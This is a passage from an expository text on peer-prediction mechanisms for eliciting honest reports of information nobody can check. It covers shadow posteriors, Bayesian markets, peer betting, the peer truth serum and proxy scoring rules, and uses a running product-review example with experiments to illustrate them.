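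This is weaker than a dominant strategy, because she still has to trust that the others are honest, but stronger than an ordinary equilibrium, because she doesn't need to be right about anyone's prior. For this to hold, each buyer must think that at least two types are possible and that they please buyers at different rates strictly between 0 and 1. She must also think that the other buyers' experiences depend on the same type as hers, which excludes the camera expert among people who learn nothing. Buyers may disagree about the prior, the number of types, and how often each type pleases.

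There are other equilibria besides honesty. Waggoner and Chen prove that whenever agents choose from a finite list of reports, some equilibrium is uninformative. Their proof removes the signals, which leaves an ordinary game with the same payments. That game has an equilibrium by Nash's theorem, and agents who ignore their signals can play it in the original game too. For example, if the basic scheme accepts whole percentages, all buyers can report 99% before and 100% after. The payer then records h for everyone, and each buyer receives almost 2 euros, while ordinary buyers who are honest average about 1.55.

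### Letting the payer do the updating

Stating a probability twice is tedious, and most people would rather say "good" or "bad" after the stay. In Witkowski and Parkes's other scheme, each agent gives one forecast before the experience and reports only h or l after it. The payer combines the forecast and the report into a "shadow posterior", which it uses in place of a second forecast.

The obvious method leads her to report her experience truthfully but misstate her first number. It adds a fixed step $\delta$ to that number if she reports h, subtracts $\delta$ if she reports l, and scores both the first number and the result, the shadow posterior, by the quadratic rule. An ordinary buyer expects h 65% of the time, so if she gave 0.65 as her first number, the step would go up more often than down and the shadow posterior would be too high on average. With a step of 0.1, she does best to say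 0.635 instead.

The best distortion depends only on her forecast and the step, so the payer can apply it for her, and then she does best to state 0.65. Witkowski and Parkes also found a shorter version that uses only one score. If she first says $y$, and $x$ is 1 for a report of h and 0 for l, the payer scores the number

$$(1-2\delta)\,y + 2\delta x$$

against another buyer's report.

The step mustn't be too large, and a short calculation shows why. Write $g$ for the gap $p(h)-p(l)$ between her two possible forecasts. By the formulas above, her true forecast after the experience is exactly $(1-g)p + gx$, so the payer is in effect using $2\delta$ as a guess at $g$. If she is honest, the payer's number misses her true forecast by $(2\delta-g)(x-p)$, which costs her on average

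$$(2\delta-g)^2\,p(1-p).$$

Her best alternative is to ignore her experience, say h every time, and choose her first number so that the payer's number is always $p$. That costs her $g^2\,p(1-p)$. Honesty costs her less when $2\delta$ is less than $2g$, so the step has to be smaller than the gap. Witkowski and Parkes also allow a step equal to the gap, but then the two plans can tie. In the version with two scores, the step can be up to twice the gap. In the one-score version, the payer should also avoid a step of exactly one half, because then the first number has no effect on the payment.

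With a step of 0.05, the running example works out as follows.

| Buyer | First forecast | Payer's number if she says h | Payer's number if she says l | Her true forecast after l |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Optimistic | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

The ordinary buyer and the optimistic rater both do best to report l after a bad experience. Falsely reporting h would cost the buyer about 2 cents and the rater about 0.9 cents.

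The payer no longer needs to know anyone's prior, but does need to know a lower bound on everyone's gap. An ordinary buyer's gap is 0.18 and the optimistic rater's is 0.09, because someone who is nearly sure of the type learns little from one experience. With a step of 0.15, ordinary buyers would be honest, but the optimistic rater would say 0.73 before trying the product and then report h whatever happened. For a buyer who gave H a prior of 0.99, the step would have to be below about 0.012, so the reward for honesty would be tiny. The basic scheme with two forecasts doesn't need this bound.

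Both schemes work only for questions with two answers. With more answers, the change in an agent's forecast may not show which experience the agent had. A guest who gives a hotel four stars may well expect more fours and more fives than she did before her stay. She would also have to state a whole distribution instead of one number, which Witkowski and Parkes think is too much to ask.

### Betting on the number of yes answers

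Most people understand a bet, but few have ever stated a probability for money. *Bayesian markets to elicit private information* (Baillon, 2017) replaces the forecast with a bet on an asset whose value is the share of people who answer yes to a question such as "Are you satisfied with your life?" If 70% say yes, the asset is worth 70 cents.

Everyone first answers the question. The payer then draws a price at random between 0 and 1 euro. People who said yes may buy the asset at that price, and people who said no may sell it. All trades are with the payer, who buys from the sellers only if most of the buyers also want to trade at that price, and sells to the buyers only if most of the sellers do.

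Suppose the question is whether the buyer had a good experience. Satisfied buyers think the asset is worth 0.71 and disappointed ones 0.54, so both sides want to trade only when the price is between the two. A satisfied buyer who says yes then expects an average profit of $(0.71-0.54)^2/2$, about 1.4 cents. If she says no, she can only sell, and she profits from that only at a price above 0.71. Nobody buys at that price, so the payer won't trade with her. The same reasoning applies in reverse to a disappointed buyer.

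The market also removes the incentive for everyone to give the same answer. If everyone says yes, there are no sellers, so nobody trades or earns anything. In the one other equilibrium, everyone answers the opposite of the truth, but this pays no better than honesty and people would have to coordinate on it. The payer has to subsidise the profits, which costs up to one euro per participant.

Baillon assumes a common prior, though the payer needn't know it. He shows that people still have an incentive to answer honestly when their priors differ somewhat, roughly as long as each person's forecast is closer to those of people with the same answer than to those of people with the opposite answer. The optimistic rater's forecast of 0.73 is close to the satisfied buyers' 0.71, so she says yes, buys at any price up to 0.71, and expects to make 1.9 cents, more than any ordinary buyer does. Baillon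 also advises against using the market to ask about shameful behaviour, because people tend to underestimate how often others break social norms, or with people who think they are fundamentally different from everyone else.

*Follow the money, not the majority* (Baillon, Tereick and Wang, 2025) builds on these markets to combine people's information about events that will never be resolved.

A bet can also elicit signals without a common prior. In *Simple bets to elicit private signals* (Baillon and Xu, 2021), people choose between a bet on the rating of an item they have tried and a bet on the rating of a randomly drawn one. The idea is that someone's general optimism raises her expectations of both items, so only her own experience separates them. People don't have to be alike or risk neutral, but the method requires a set of comparable items. Whether it works for the optimistic rater depends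 on the set. If all the items come from the manufacturer she likes, her probability for H is 0.71 for the product she tried and 0.9 for a random one, so she bets on the random one. If the other items come from other firms, and she gives their products 0.5, she still bets on the one she tried.

### Peer betting

The simplest of these bets, the peer betting scheme in *Peer betting to elicit unverifiable information* (Baillon, Peker and van der Zee, 2025), does not use a market. The payer announces the share of yes answers that people would expect in advance, which is 65% in the running example. Someone who says yes earns the actual share minus the announced share, and someone who says no earns the announced share minus the actual share. If 75% say yes, each person who said yes earns 10 cents on a one-euro stake, and each person who said no loses 10 cents. The payer cancels all bets if everyone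 gives the same answer.

A satisfied buyer expects a share of 71%, which is above 65%, so she says yes. A disappointed buyer expects 54% and says no. Baillon and colleagues require everyone to start from the same expected share, but not from a full common prior, so people can disagree about how far the true share might be from it. They think a shared starting expectation is plausible when the question is new and neither answer seems more likely, or when everyone has seen the results of an earlier survey.

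The optimistic rater starts from 81%. After her bad experience she expects 73%, which is still above the announced 65%, so she says yes and expects to earn 8 cents. The payer here compares her report with a public forecast, whereas in Witkowski and Parkes's schemes the payer compares it with her own earlier forecast. Buyers are honest under peer betting if their prior for H is between about 0.35 and 0.79, and under the peer-prediction method if it is between about 0.29 and 0.74. Both methods therefore work with about the same amount of disagreement, but the bet is far easier to explain.

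The stake must also be large enough to make trying the product worth the effort. Before trying it, an ordinary buyer expects to gain about 8 cents per euro staked by trying it and answering honestly, and nothing by guessing. If the buyer values that effort at one euro, the stake has to exceed 12.50 euros.

### Two experiments with peer betting

Baillon and colleagues first tested whether the bet makes people work for a signal. In May 2020 they showed 210 American students ten pairs of boxes with yellow and blue balls. In one pair, the boxes held 120 yellow and 80 blue balls in total, and the students knew which box had more yellow balls but not how many it had. A virtual coin flip had selected one box of each pair, and the students had to say which. They could see a ball from the selected box first if they correctly counted the zeros in a grid of zeros and ones.

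The first group got a flat £3.25. The second also won 20p for each right pick and lost 20p for each wrong one. The third bet on the others' picks. If the announced share for a box was 60% and 82% chose it, everyone who had chosen it won 22p.

| Payment | Increase in the share of draws that students worked for, compared with a flat fee |
|---|---|
| Peer betting | 14 to 16 percentage points |
| Payment for correct picks | 23 percentage points |

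Peer betting achieved about two thirds of what paying for accuracy did, without using the right answers. In all three groups, students who had drawn a ball mostly picked the box it pointed to. Even on a flat fee, students did a fair amount of counting. The experiment tests effort far better than honesty, since the students had no reason to lie about the ball. It also gave everyone the same starting expectation, so no one was in the optimistic rater's position.

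In the other experiment, students had a real temptation to lie. In October and November 2020, Baillon and colleagues asked students in Britain whether eight statements about breaches of Covid-19 guidance were true of them. One was that they might have stood less than two metres from the next person in a queue during the past week. The first survey, of 50 students paid a flat fee, supplied the announced shares. Over the next two weeks, 642 others took part. Some got a flat £1.75, some got the same fee and also saw the previous week's answers, and the rest saw those answers and bet on whether that week's share would be higher or lower.

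Students who bet were about 10 percentage points more likely than the flat-fee group to admit a breach in the first of these weeks, and 8 to 9 points more likely in the second. Seeing the previous week's answers without betting made no clear difference. Baillon and colleagues also measured response time as a sign of effort. Bettors took nearly three seconds longer per question in the first week, but in the second week they were no slower than people who had only seen the old answers.

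Betting had no effect when the question was whether the student had done these things at least twice. Baillon and colleagues suggest that it is harder to blame other people for a second breach, so admitting it is more embarrassing. In their model, someone admits a breach only if the discomfort of lying and the money she expects to gain by telling the truth together outweigh the embarrassment. The stakes were small, so the money could outweigh only mild embarrassment.

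As in the survey of psychologists, the true rates are unknown, and the bet itself could also explain the extra admissions. In the first week, the announced shares came from people with no incentive to admit anything, so a student who expected the bets to bring out more admissions would do best to say "true" to everything, whatever she had done. This is less of a worry in the second week, when the announced shares came from students who had also been betting. The effect that week was still nearly as large.

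## The peer truth serum: paying more for answers that are rare in the public record

Peer betting compares the buyers' answers with a share that the payer announces in advance. The peer truth serum also uses a public number, but the payer takes it from earlier reports and updates it as new ones arrive. It works for any number of possible answers and asks each agent only what she observed. It modifies the simplest scheme, payment for agreement, which pays two agents a fixed sum whenever their reports match.

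### What payment for agreement elicits

Waggoner and Chen proved that paying for agreement elicits what the players know in common. Both players can work out the answer that this shared knowledge supports, so they always match, and either loses by changing her answer. A player who also uses her private information will sometimes give a different answer and miss the payment. The two buyers in the running example share only the prior, which makes h the more likely experience, so both say h.

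Players who start out honest may end up with a worse answer than the common-knowledge one. Waggoner and Chen give an example that can be described as a card game. A card shows a star with probability 0.40, a plain triangle with probability 0.35 and a striped triangle with probability 0.25. Ann sees only the shape and Bea sees only whether the card has stripes. Each names a shape, and they earn a euro if they agree.

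If Bea is honest, she says "triangle" for a striped card and "star" for a plain one, because 53% of plain cards show a star. When Ann sees a triangle, she thinks the card is plain with probability 0.58, in which case Bea will say "star". So Ann does best to say "star" whatever she sees, and then Bea does best to say "star" too. On a striped card, both are certain that the shape is a triangle, but both say "star". If they had used only their common knowledge, they would have said "triangle", which is right 60% of the time. Waggoner and Chen show that the same reasoning can lead players to the wrong answer even when both are almost always nearly certain of the right one.

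Numerical estimates are safer. If the payment falls as the squared distance between two estimates grows, this kind of reasoning leads the players to the average that their common knowledge supports. For other questions, Waggoner and Chen suggest placing a trusted player in a few randomly chosen games, perhaps one in a thousand.

Paying agents for agreement does elicit their private observations if each thinks others are most likely to observe what she did. Faltings, Jurca and Radanovic (2017), in *Peer Truth Serum*, call such beliefs self-dominating. Someone who counts twelve customers in a restaurant probably thinks another person counting at the same moment would also get twelve, so she does best to report twelve. The agents don't need a common prior, since each only has to report the observation she thinks others are most likely to make. But the disappointed buyer thinks another buyer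 will see h with probability 0.54, so her beliefs aren't self-dominating and she reports h.

### Dividing by the public share

The peer truth serum corrects for this by paying more for a match on a rarer answer.

1. The payer publishes the share of each answer among all past reports. This is the public distribution, $R$. He starts the tally with a few invented reports, such as one of each answer, so that no share is zero.
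2. In each round, at least two agents privately report what they observed.
3. An agent who reports $r$ receives $1/R[r]$ if her peer in the same round also reported $r$, and nothing otherwise.
4. The payer adds the new reports to the tally and publishes the new shares.

If 65% of past reports are h, two buyers who both say h get 1.54 euros each, and two who both say l get 2.86 euros each. Radanovic and Faltings's version of the Bayesian truth serum also divides the payment by how common an answer is, but it takes that figure from the peer's forecast, which the payer has to ask for.

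Jurca and Faltings (2011) designed the scheme in *Incentives for Answering Hypothetical Questions* for questions such as how fast the economy would grow if the central bank raised interest rates. Nobody can check the answer if the bank leaves rates unchanged. The scheme extends their earlier one for polls with two answers, described in *Incentives for Expressing Opinions in Online Polls*.

Suppose that the other agents are honest. An agent who observed $o$ and reports $y$ matches her peer with probability $\Pr[y \mid o]$, so she expects $\Pr[y \mid o]/R[y]$. If $R$ equals the common prior, this is the factor by which her observation raised the probability she gives to $y$. She does best to be honest if her observation raises its own probability by the largest factor:

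$$\frac{\Pr[o \mid o]}{\Pr[o]} > \frac{\Pr[y \mid o]}{\Pr[y]} \quad \text{for every } y \neq o.$$

By Bayes' rule, this is equivalent to the self-predicting condition of Radanovic and Faltings. With two answers, it requires only that seeing an answer makes an agent expect it more often from others. At $R[h] = 0.65$, a disappointed buyer expects to be paid 0.46/0.35, or 1.33 euros, for saying l and 0.54/0.65, or 0.82 euros, for saying h. A satisfied buyer expects 1.09 euros for saying h and 0.82 for saying l.

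The agents need a common prior, but they can react to their observations in different ways. One disappointed buyer may lower her forecast for h to 0.54, while another, who mostly blames bad luck, lowers it only to 0.62. Both forecasts are below 0.65, so both buyers report l.

A buyer who hasn't tried the product and believes the published shares expects one euro whatever she reports, because a report of $r$ matches with probability $R[r]$ and then earns her $1/R[r]$. Faltings and colleagues call this property arbitrage-free. The payer can subtract one euro from every payment so that such buyers earn nothing on average.

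A buyer who tries the product and reports honestly earns 1.18 euros on average, 0.18 more than without trying it. To cover an effort worth one euro, the payer has to multiply the payments by 5.69, which makes them 8.75 for a match on h and 16.25 for a match on l. Jurca and Faltings's computer search found the same amounts for the cheapest payment table in the running example, but it required the payer to know the prior, which he now takes from past reports.

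The factor $1/R$ also has a meaning in terms of scoring rules. Suppose the payer judges his published shares by the logarithmic rule against one more buyer's answer. If he adds a report of $r$ to a tally of $n$ reports, $R[r]$ rises by about $(1-R[r])/n$ and every other share shrinks by about one part in $n$. The logarithmic score therefore changes by about

$$\frac1n\left(\frac{1}{R[r]}-1\right) \text{ if the buyer answers } r, \qquad -\frac1n \text{ if she does not.}$$

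Multiplied by $n$, this equals the peer truth serum's payment minus one euro. The payer therefore pays each agent for how much her report improves the public distribution, as measured on her peer's report.

### When beliefs and the public distribution differ

So far $R$ has matched the agents' prior. If it doesn't, a buyer who thinks her peer will say h with probability $p$ expects to be paid $p/R[h]$ for saying h and $(1-p)/(1-R[h])$ for saying l. The expected payment for h is higher exactly when $p$ is above $R[h]$, the published share of h, so in that case she says h whatever her own experience was.

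| Buyer (her chance that the peer says h) | $R[h]=0.50$: h / l | $R[h]=0.65$: h / l | $R[h]=0.90$: h / l |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, saw h (0.71) | 1.42 / 0.58 | 1.09 / 0.82 | 0.79 / 2.88 |
| Ordinary, saw l (0.54) | 1.07 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 1.33 | 0.60 / 4.64 |
| Optimistic, saw l (0.73) | 1.47 / 0.53 | 1.13 / 0.76 | 0.82 / 2.66 |

Ordinary buyers are honest only while $R[h]$ lies between 0.54 and 0.71. If 90% of past reports are h, even a satisfied buyer reports l, and if only 50% are h, even a disappointed buyer reports h. Faltings and colleagues give a general bound on how far $R$ may differ from the prior. In the running example, it allows 14% in either direction for each answer, which keeps $R[h]$ between 0.60 and 0.70, a slightly narrower range than necessary.

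At $R[h]=0.65$, the optimistic rater says h after her bad experience because she expects 1.13 euros for h and 0.76 for l. She faces the same choice as in peer betting with an announced share of 65%. She would be honest if $R[h]$ were between 0.73 and 0.83, but then satisfied ordinary buyers would say l. No public distribution makes everyone honest, and publishing more reviews doesn't change that, just as under the peer-prediction method. But as the reviews reveal the type, the gap between her forecast and the others' shrinks.

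### Lies that improve the public distribution

The lies in the table all push the published share towards what the buyers believed before they tried the product. Faltings and colleagues build their main result on this. An agent's expected payment for reporting $y$ is the product of two factors:

$$\frac{\Pr[y\mid o]}{R[y]} = \frac{\Pr[y\mid o]}{\Pr[y]} \times \frac{\Pr[y]}{R[y]}.$$

The self-predicting condition makes the first factor largest for the answer she observed. The second factor is above one for any answer whose published share is lower than her prior. She lies only if another answer has a second factor large enough to make up for its smaller first factor.

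Faltings and colleagues call a strategy helpful if the agent is honest whenever $R$ is close to her prior, and never falsely reports an answer whose published share is above her prior. They call a prior informed if, for every answer, the prior and the true frequency lie on the same side of the published share. For example, residents who know about a fire will rightly expect more smoke than last week's pollution readings show.

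If agents have informed priors and use helpful strategies, $R$ converges to the true frequencies. Suppose the published share of h is too high. Informed buyers then don't think it too low, so under helpful strategies nobody falsely reports h. New reports contain h at most as often as buyers experience it, so its share falls towards the true one. The same holds for every answer, so no share stays too high. Since the shares add up to one, none can stay too low either.

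In the running example, suppose the product is of type H, so that 85% of buyers like it, and the seller's friends have written the first ten reviews, nine of them good. Buyers know who wrote those reviews and ignore them, but the payer counts them. Two buyers report in each round, and in this run every buyer happens to have a good experience.

| Round | Published share of h | Buyers' forecast of h after l / after h | What they report |
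|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.54 / 0.71 | l, whatever they saw |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.54 / 0.71 | l, whatever they saw |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.54 / 0.71 | the truth |
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.65 / 0.80 | the truth |
| 5 | 0.72 | 0.76 / 0.83 | h, whatever they saw |
| 6 | 0.75 | 0.76 / 0.83 | h, whatever they saw |
| 7 | 0.77 | 0.76 / 0.83 | the truth |

Four false reports undo the distortion caused by the seller's friends. The honest reports in rounds 3 and 4 then make later buyers more optimistic, and their forecasts exceed the published share until buyers who report h regardless of what they saw close the gap. Jurca and Faltings's proof of convergence follows this pattern. Agents push $R$ back whenever it leaves the range where honest reporting earns the most. While $R$ is in that range, they report honestly and others can learn from their reports. The buyers must work out for themselves which past reports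 were honest.

Faltings and colleagues illustrate helpful reporting with three possible answers, x, y and z. The published shares are one third each, the true frequencies are 0.55, 0.40 and 0.05, and the agents have an informed prior of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1.

| Observation | Chance that the peer saw x / y / z | Expected payment for x / y / z |
|---|---|---|
| x | 0.7 / 0.2 / 0.1 | 2.1 / 0.6 / 0.3 |
| y | 0.4 / 0.5 / 0.1 | 1.2 / 1.5 / 0.3 |
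| z | 0.4 / 0.4 / 0.2 | 1.2 / 1.2 / 0.6 |

Agents who saw x or y report honestly. An agent who saw z now thinks z is twice as common as she did before, but its published share is more than three times her prior, so she reports x or y instead. The share of z then falls faster than it would if she were honest. Once it is less than half the share of x and less than half the share of y, her best choice is to report z. If the prior had been one third for each answer, like the published shares, honesty would have been the best choice from the start.

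### What any such scheme can achieve

To find out whether another payment formula could do without these conditions, Faltings and colleagues consider every scheme in which the payer asks only for the observation, doesn't know the agents' beliefs and lets them react to their observations in different ways. In the table, "honest" means that some scheme makes honesty a strict equilibrium, and "converges" means that agents may lie but the public distribution still approaches the true frequencies.

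| Agents' prior | Own observation is the likeliest for others | Own observation rises by the largest factor | Any reaction to observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to $R$ | Honest | Honest | Impossible |
| Informed | Honest | Converges | Impossible |
| Any | Honest | Impossible | Impossible |

Paying for agreement achieves every result in the column for agents who think their own observation is the most likely. The peer truth serum achieves the other two positive results. Faltings and colleagues prove that it is the only arbitrage-free scheme that does, apart from versions that multiply its payments by a positive number or add an amount that doesn't depend on the agent's own report.

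The argument for this has two steps. First, the payer wants honest reports even from agents who learn almost nothing from their observation. An agent who believes exactly the published shares must therefore expect the same payment for every answer, or she would prefer one answer regardless of what a weak observation showed her. Second, with three or more answers, an agent whose report doesn't match must get an amount that doesn't depend on her report. Her report can then affect her payment only through a bonus for matching, which must be proportional to $1/R$ to keep an agent who believes the published shares indifferent.

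The conditions on beliefs are necessary for similar reasons. If seeing y raised an agent's probability for x by a larger factor than it raised her probability for y, she would report x even if $R$ matched her prior. If agents may have any prior, the published shares could already be correct while the agents wrongly think them too low or too high. Since an agent can't tell this case from one in which her prior is more accurate than the shares, her reports will push the shares away from the truth.

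The table assumes that agents with informed priors all have the same prior, but this isn't necessary when there are only two answers. Informed agents whose priors differ still agree on which answer is too rare in the public distribution, so their false reports all move it in the right direction. The optimistic rater can therefore be useful. If $R[h]$ is 0.65, her false report of h moves the share towards 0.85 if the product is of type H, but away from 0.45 if it is of type L.

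With three or more answers, differing priors can keep the published shares from converging to the true frequencies, even if all the priors are informed. In the counterexample, the true frequencies of x, y and z are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, and the published shares $R$ start at 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Each agent wrongly assumes that everyone else has prior $R$ and is therefore honest. When the share of y falls below 0.2, agents who saw z say y. When it rises above 0.2, agents who saw y say x. The share of y therefore stays near 0.2, while x stays too common and z too rare.

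### Priors that have to stay ahead

A prior stops being informed as soon as the published share lies between it and the truth, so the agents have to keep improving their beliefs to stay closer to the truth than the shares they read. In the example with x, y and z, the agents' prior of 0.1 for z is better than the published share of one third but still twice the true frequency. If they never revised it, they would start falsely reporting z once its share fell below about 0.08, and the share would stay near 0.08 instead of falling to 0.05.

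A prior that is wrong from the start does more harm. Suppose all buyers are as optimistic as the optimistic rater, the product is of type L, and $R[h]$ is 0.65. Everybody reports h, because even disappointed buyers expect 73% of their peers to see h. Once $R[h]$ rises above 0.73, buyers report honestly, fewer than half of them report h, and $R[h]$ falls back. It settles near 0.73, although only 45% of buyers like the product. The honest reports made above 0.73 could eventually correct buyers' beliefs, but only if later buyers can tell them from the false ones.

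When a buyer's best report is the same whatever they see, they also have no reason to try the product. In rounds 5 and 6 of the running example, a buyer could report h without opening the parcel. The public distribution then moves towards what buyers already believed, and the payer learns nothing from their experience.

False reports also tend to spread until everyone gives the same answer. In the three-answer example, suppose all agents who saw z decide to say x. An agent who saw y now thinks her peer will say x or y with probability 0.5 each, so she expects 1.5 euros for either answer. If a few agents who saw y also say x, the rest expect to earn more by saying x too. Once everybody says x, each gets 3 euros, and anyone who switches to another answer gets nothing. Everybody saying y would be just as stable. Faltings and colleagues note that there is one such equilibrium for every answer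 whose published share is too low, and that agents have no obvious way to choose among them. They argue that this matters less when one answer is much more common than the rest, because then only that answer's initial share is likely to be too low.

With three or more answers, an agent's best reply to honest peers need not be helpful. Suppose buyers rate a product "one star", "two stars" or "good", with a common prior of 5%, 5% and 90%, and published shares of 10%, 5.1% and 84.9%. Buyers who would give one star expect their peers to give these ratings with probabilities of 15%, 14% and 71%. Their expected payment is 1.50 euros for "one star", 2.75 for "two stars" and 0.84 for "good", so they say "two stars", although its share is already slightly above their prior. Faltings and colleagues prove only that a helpful equilibrium exists, for instance one in which everybody names the first answer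 on the list whose share is too low.

Even when $R$ matches the prior, buyers can earn more by colluding. At $R[h]=0.65$, honest buyers average 1.18 euros, while buyers who all say l get 2.86 each. The payment for l shrinks as its share grows, but buyers can alternate between l and h to keep both shares near one half and collect about 2 euros per report without trying the product. In *Incentives for Effort in Crowdsourcing Using the Peer Truth Serum*, Radanovic, Faltings and Jurca (2016) list collusion and the need for a known $R$ as the scheme's two main drawbacks. Their remedy is to estimate $R$ from the answers to many similar questions.

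### Swissnoise

In April 2013 researchers in Lausanne opened a public website where people could predict Swiss referendums, sports results and other events. For each event, the site randomly assigned users either to a prediction market, where they traded shares that pay out if an outcome occurs, or to the peer truth serum (Garcin and Faltings, *Swissnoise*, 2014). Everyone played with virtual money, and the user with the highest profit each week won a gift card worth 20 Swiss francs.

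Garcin and Faltings presented the peer truth serum as a lottery. A user bought tickets for up to five days and picked an outcome. Every midnight the site matched each ticket with another user's and, if the two agreed, paid a reward that rose with $1/R$. Over 32 events, the outcome to which the peer truth serum gave a probability above 50% came true 72% of the time, compared with 62% for the market. The gap is about three events, which is too small to support more than Garcin and Faltings's conclusion that the two perform similarly.

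For events with two outcomes, users began picking whichever was less likely, for the larger reward. Every day the rare answer became the common one, and the published probability swung around one half. Garcin and Faltings stopped this by calculating $R$ from the last five days instead of one. They attribute the behaviour to a taste for risk, but the weekly prize probably contributed, since a contest that rewards only the top user encourages risky bets. The prize also distorted the market, where some users sold everything on Sunday night to cash in their profits before the site chose the winner.

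The site also predicted three referendums held on 24 November 2013. The peer truth serum and the market both correctly forecast that voters would reject a cap on top salaries. Both wrongly forecast that voters would accept tax deductions for parents who look after their own children, as did a professional opinion poll. For a higher motorway charge, which voters rejected, the peer truth serum did better than the market. On 7 November the peer truth serum's forecast for the salary cap suddenly dropped to the level of the opinion poll, and Garcin and Faltings think that users had seen the poll and adjusted. Strangers can easily agree on a published poll, which would be a problem for a payer who wants independent judgements.

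### Counting cameras and logging walks

Other tests come closer to ordinary paid work. In *Incentives to Counter Bias in Human Computation*, Faltings, Pu and colleagues (2014) asked workers on Mechanical Turk to count the cameras, phones and binoculars in a photo of a crowd. There were 34. To create a bias, they told some workers that such images show 60 devices on average. One payment scheme was a flat 5 cents. Another paid 1 cent, plus 4 cents if the worker's count was within one of another worker's. A version of the peer truth serum also paid 1 cent plus a bonus for agreement, but the bonus was 6 cents for most counts and only 1 cent for counts close to 60.

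| Payment, for workers told "60" | Distance of the average count from 34 |
|---|---|
| Flat fee | 5.6 |
| Agreement | 3.3 |
| Peer truth serum | 0.8 |
| Bayesian truth serum | 11.7 |

The improvement was statistically significant over the flat fee and narrowly missed significance over payment for agreement. When the workers had heard the correct average, 34, the peer truth serum made no clear difference. The experiment greatly simplified the formula, and a worker who reads that counts near 60 earn less may take this as a hint that 60 is wrong, so the result could reflect that hint as much as the incentive.

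The Bayesian truth serum did worse than a flat fee. Of the workers paid with it, 28.5% found the task difficult, compared with 9% under the other payment schemes. Lehmann argues more generally that simple schemes are easier to test and apply, because researchers struggle to explain complex ones to participants.

In community sensing, private individuals run pollution sensors. Faltings, Jurca and Radanovic cite simulations of this setting, based on real measurements, in which accurate readings earned much more than invented ones and only a majority of the agents could game the scheme. Radanovic and colleagues tested the version that estimates $R$ from many questions in a classroom where students graded one another's work, and report that the results agreed with the theory.

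A larger trial collected data that nobody else can observe. Timko, Niederstadt and colleagues, in *Incentive Mechanism Design for Responsible Data Governance*, asked 691 people in Germany to walk or run for 15 to 20 minutes and report seven measurements from a fitness app, such as distance, pace and energy burned. They scored one of three groups with a personalized peer truth serum, which clusters people whose other measurements are similar and gives a higher score to a measurement that is more common in the cluster than in the whole population. A higher score meant a better chance of winning 50 euros. The other two groups had a fixed chance of winning, and one of them also had to send a screenshot as proof.

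Timko and colleagues measured how far the first two groups' figures were from those of the group with screenshots. After they removed extreme values (one person reported burning 283,500 calories), the gap was 0.12 standard deviations with the peer truth serum and 0.19 with the fixed chance. The difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.054) and disappeared when they kept the extreme values. They also had to recruit the groups one after another instead of assigning people at random, and the peer-truth-serum group had 501 people while the fixed-chance group had only 90. About 60% of the people invited to the peer-truth-serum group took part, compared with 80% for the fixed-chance group, so the groups may have differed from the start. Neither group had much to gain by lying, beyond avoiding the walk.

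## Scoring forecasters against one another's forecasts

The peer truth serum pays agents whose answers match, which suits questions with a few possible answers but not questions such as how many people pandemics will kill in the next hundred years, or how many lives a mask mandate would have saved. Two careful forecasters who say 8% and 9% almost agree, but a scheme that pays only for exact matches gives them nothing. The payer can instead score each forecast by its distance from other people's forecasts.

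### A stand-in for the outcome

Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, keep the quadratic rule and replace the outcome with another forecast.

1. Each forecaster states a probability $y$.
2. The payer computes a proxy $\hat\theta$, a number that stands in for the true probability. It could be the average of all the forecasts.
3. Each forecaster receives $1-(y-\hat\theta)^2$.

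If her own report doesn't affect the proxy, a forecaster expects to earn

$$1-\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta)-\big(y-E[\hat\theta]\big)^2.$$

She therefore does best to report the value she expects the proxy to have. This equals her belief only if the proxy is unbiased, meaning that its expected value is the true probability, whatever that probability is. An unbiased proxy can still be far from that probability in any single case. An observed outcome is an unbiased proxy, since it equals 1 with the event's probability and 0 otherwise, so the ordinary quadratic rule is a special case.

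An average of forecasts is usually biased. In an example from Witkowski and colleagues, a coin is equally likely to land heads 80% or 20% of the time. Two forecasters each toss it once in private, then forecast a third toss that everyone will see. A forecaster who saw heads puts the chance of heads at 0.68, and one who saw tails puts it at 0.32. The first thinks that the other also saw heads with probability 0.68, so she expects the other's forecast to be

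$$0.68\times0.68+0.32\times0.32\approx0.56.$$

If the payer scores her against that forecast, she does best to say 0.56.

Witkowski and colleagues correct for this by moving the average away from one half. If the average is $m$, their "extremized mean" is $m^\alpha/(m^\alpha+(1-m)^\alpha)$, with $\alpha$ above 1. With $\alpha\approx1.56$, two forecasts of 0.68 give a proxy of 0.76, which is the right probability for someone who has seen two heads. A forecast of 0.68 and one of 0.32 give 0.50. The forecaster who saw heads now expects a proxy of 0.68 × 0.76 + 0.32 × 0.50 = 0.68, which is her belief. (Her own forecast is part of this proxy, so she could earn slightly more by saying 0.77, but on a one-euro stake the gain is less than a tenth of a cent.)

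The right $\alpha$ depends on how much evidence the forecasters share. If both had watched the same toss, $\alpha$ would be 1. Witkowski and colleagues concede that any proxy built from forecasts will be slightly biased in practice, but they doubt that forecasters would know the direction of the bias.

They tested the proxy on 5,728 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, a tournament that supplied US intelligence agencies with forecasts of political events. Scores on 30 questions identified the better of two forecasters an estimated 82% of the time when based on outcomes and 73% when based on the proxy. With four questions or fewer, the proxy did slightly better, presumably because a single outcome is a noisy measure. The test shows that proxy scores can rank forecasters, but not whether people would be honest if their pay depended on those scores.

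### The pull of shared information

The running example shows how far the incentive can move from truthful reporting. Suppose buyers state the probability that the product is of type H, and nobody will ever observe the type. An ordinary buyer puts this probability at 0.65 after a good experience and 0.21 after a bad one. The payer scores each buyer's report by the quadratic rule against the average report of many other buyers.

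If the others are honest, their average will be 0.59 for a product of type H and 0.41 for one of type L. A disappointed buyer expects

$$0.214\times0.59+0.786\times0.41\approx0.45,$$

so she says 0.45 instead of 0.21. A satisfied buyer says 0.53 instead of 0.65. The other buyers can work this out too. Once everyone shades their reports like this, the gap between satisfied and disappointed buyers has shrunk from 0.44 to 0.08, and another round of the same reasoning cuts it to 0.01. The reports end up at 0.5, the common prior, and the payer learns nothing about anyone's experience.

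The optimistic rater's belief is 0.71 after her bad experience, but she reports 0.54 if she expects the others to be honest and 0.5 if she knows they will all report 0.5.

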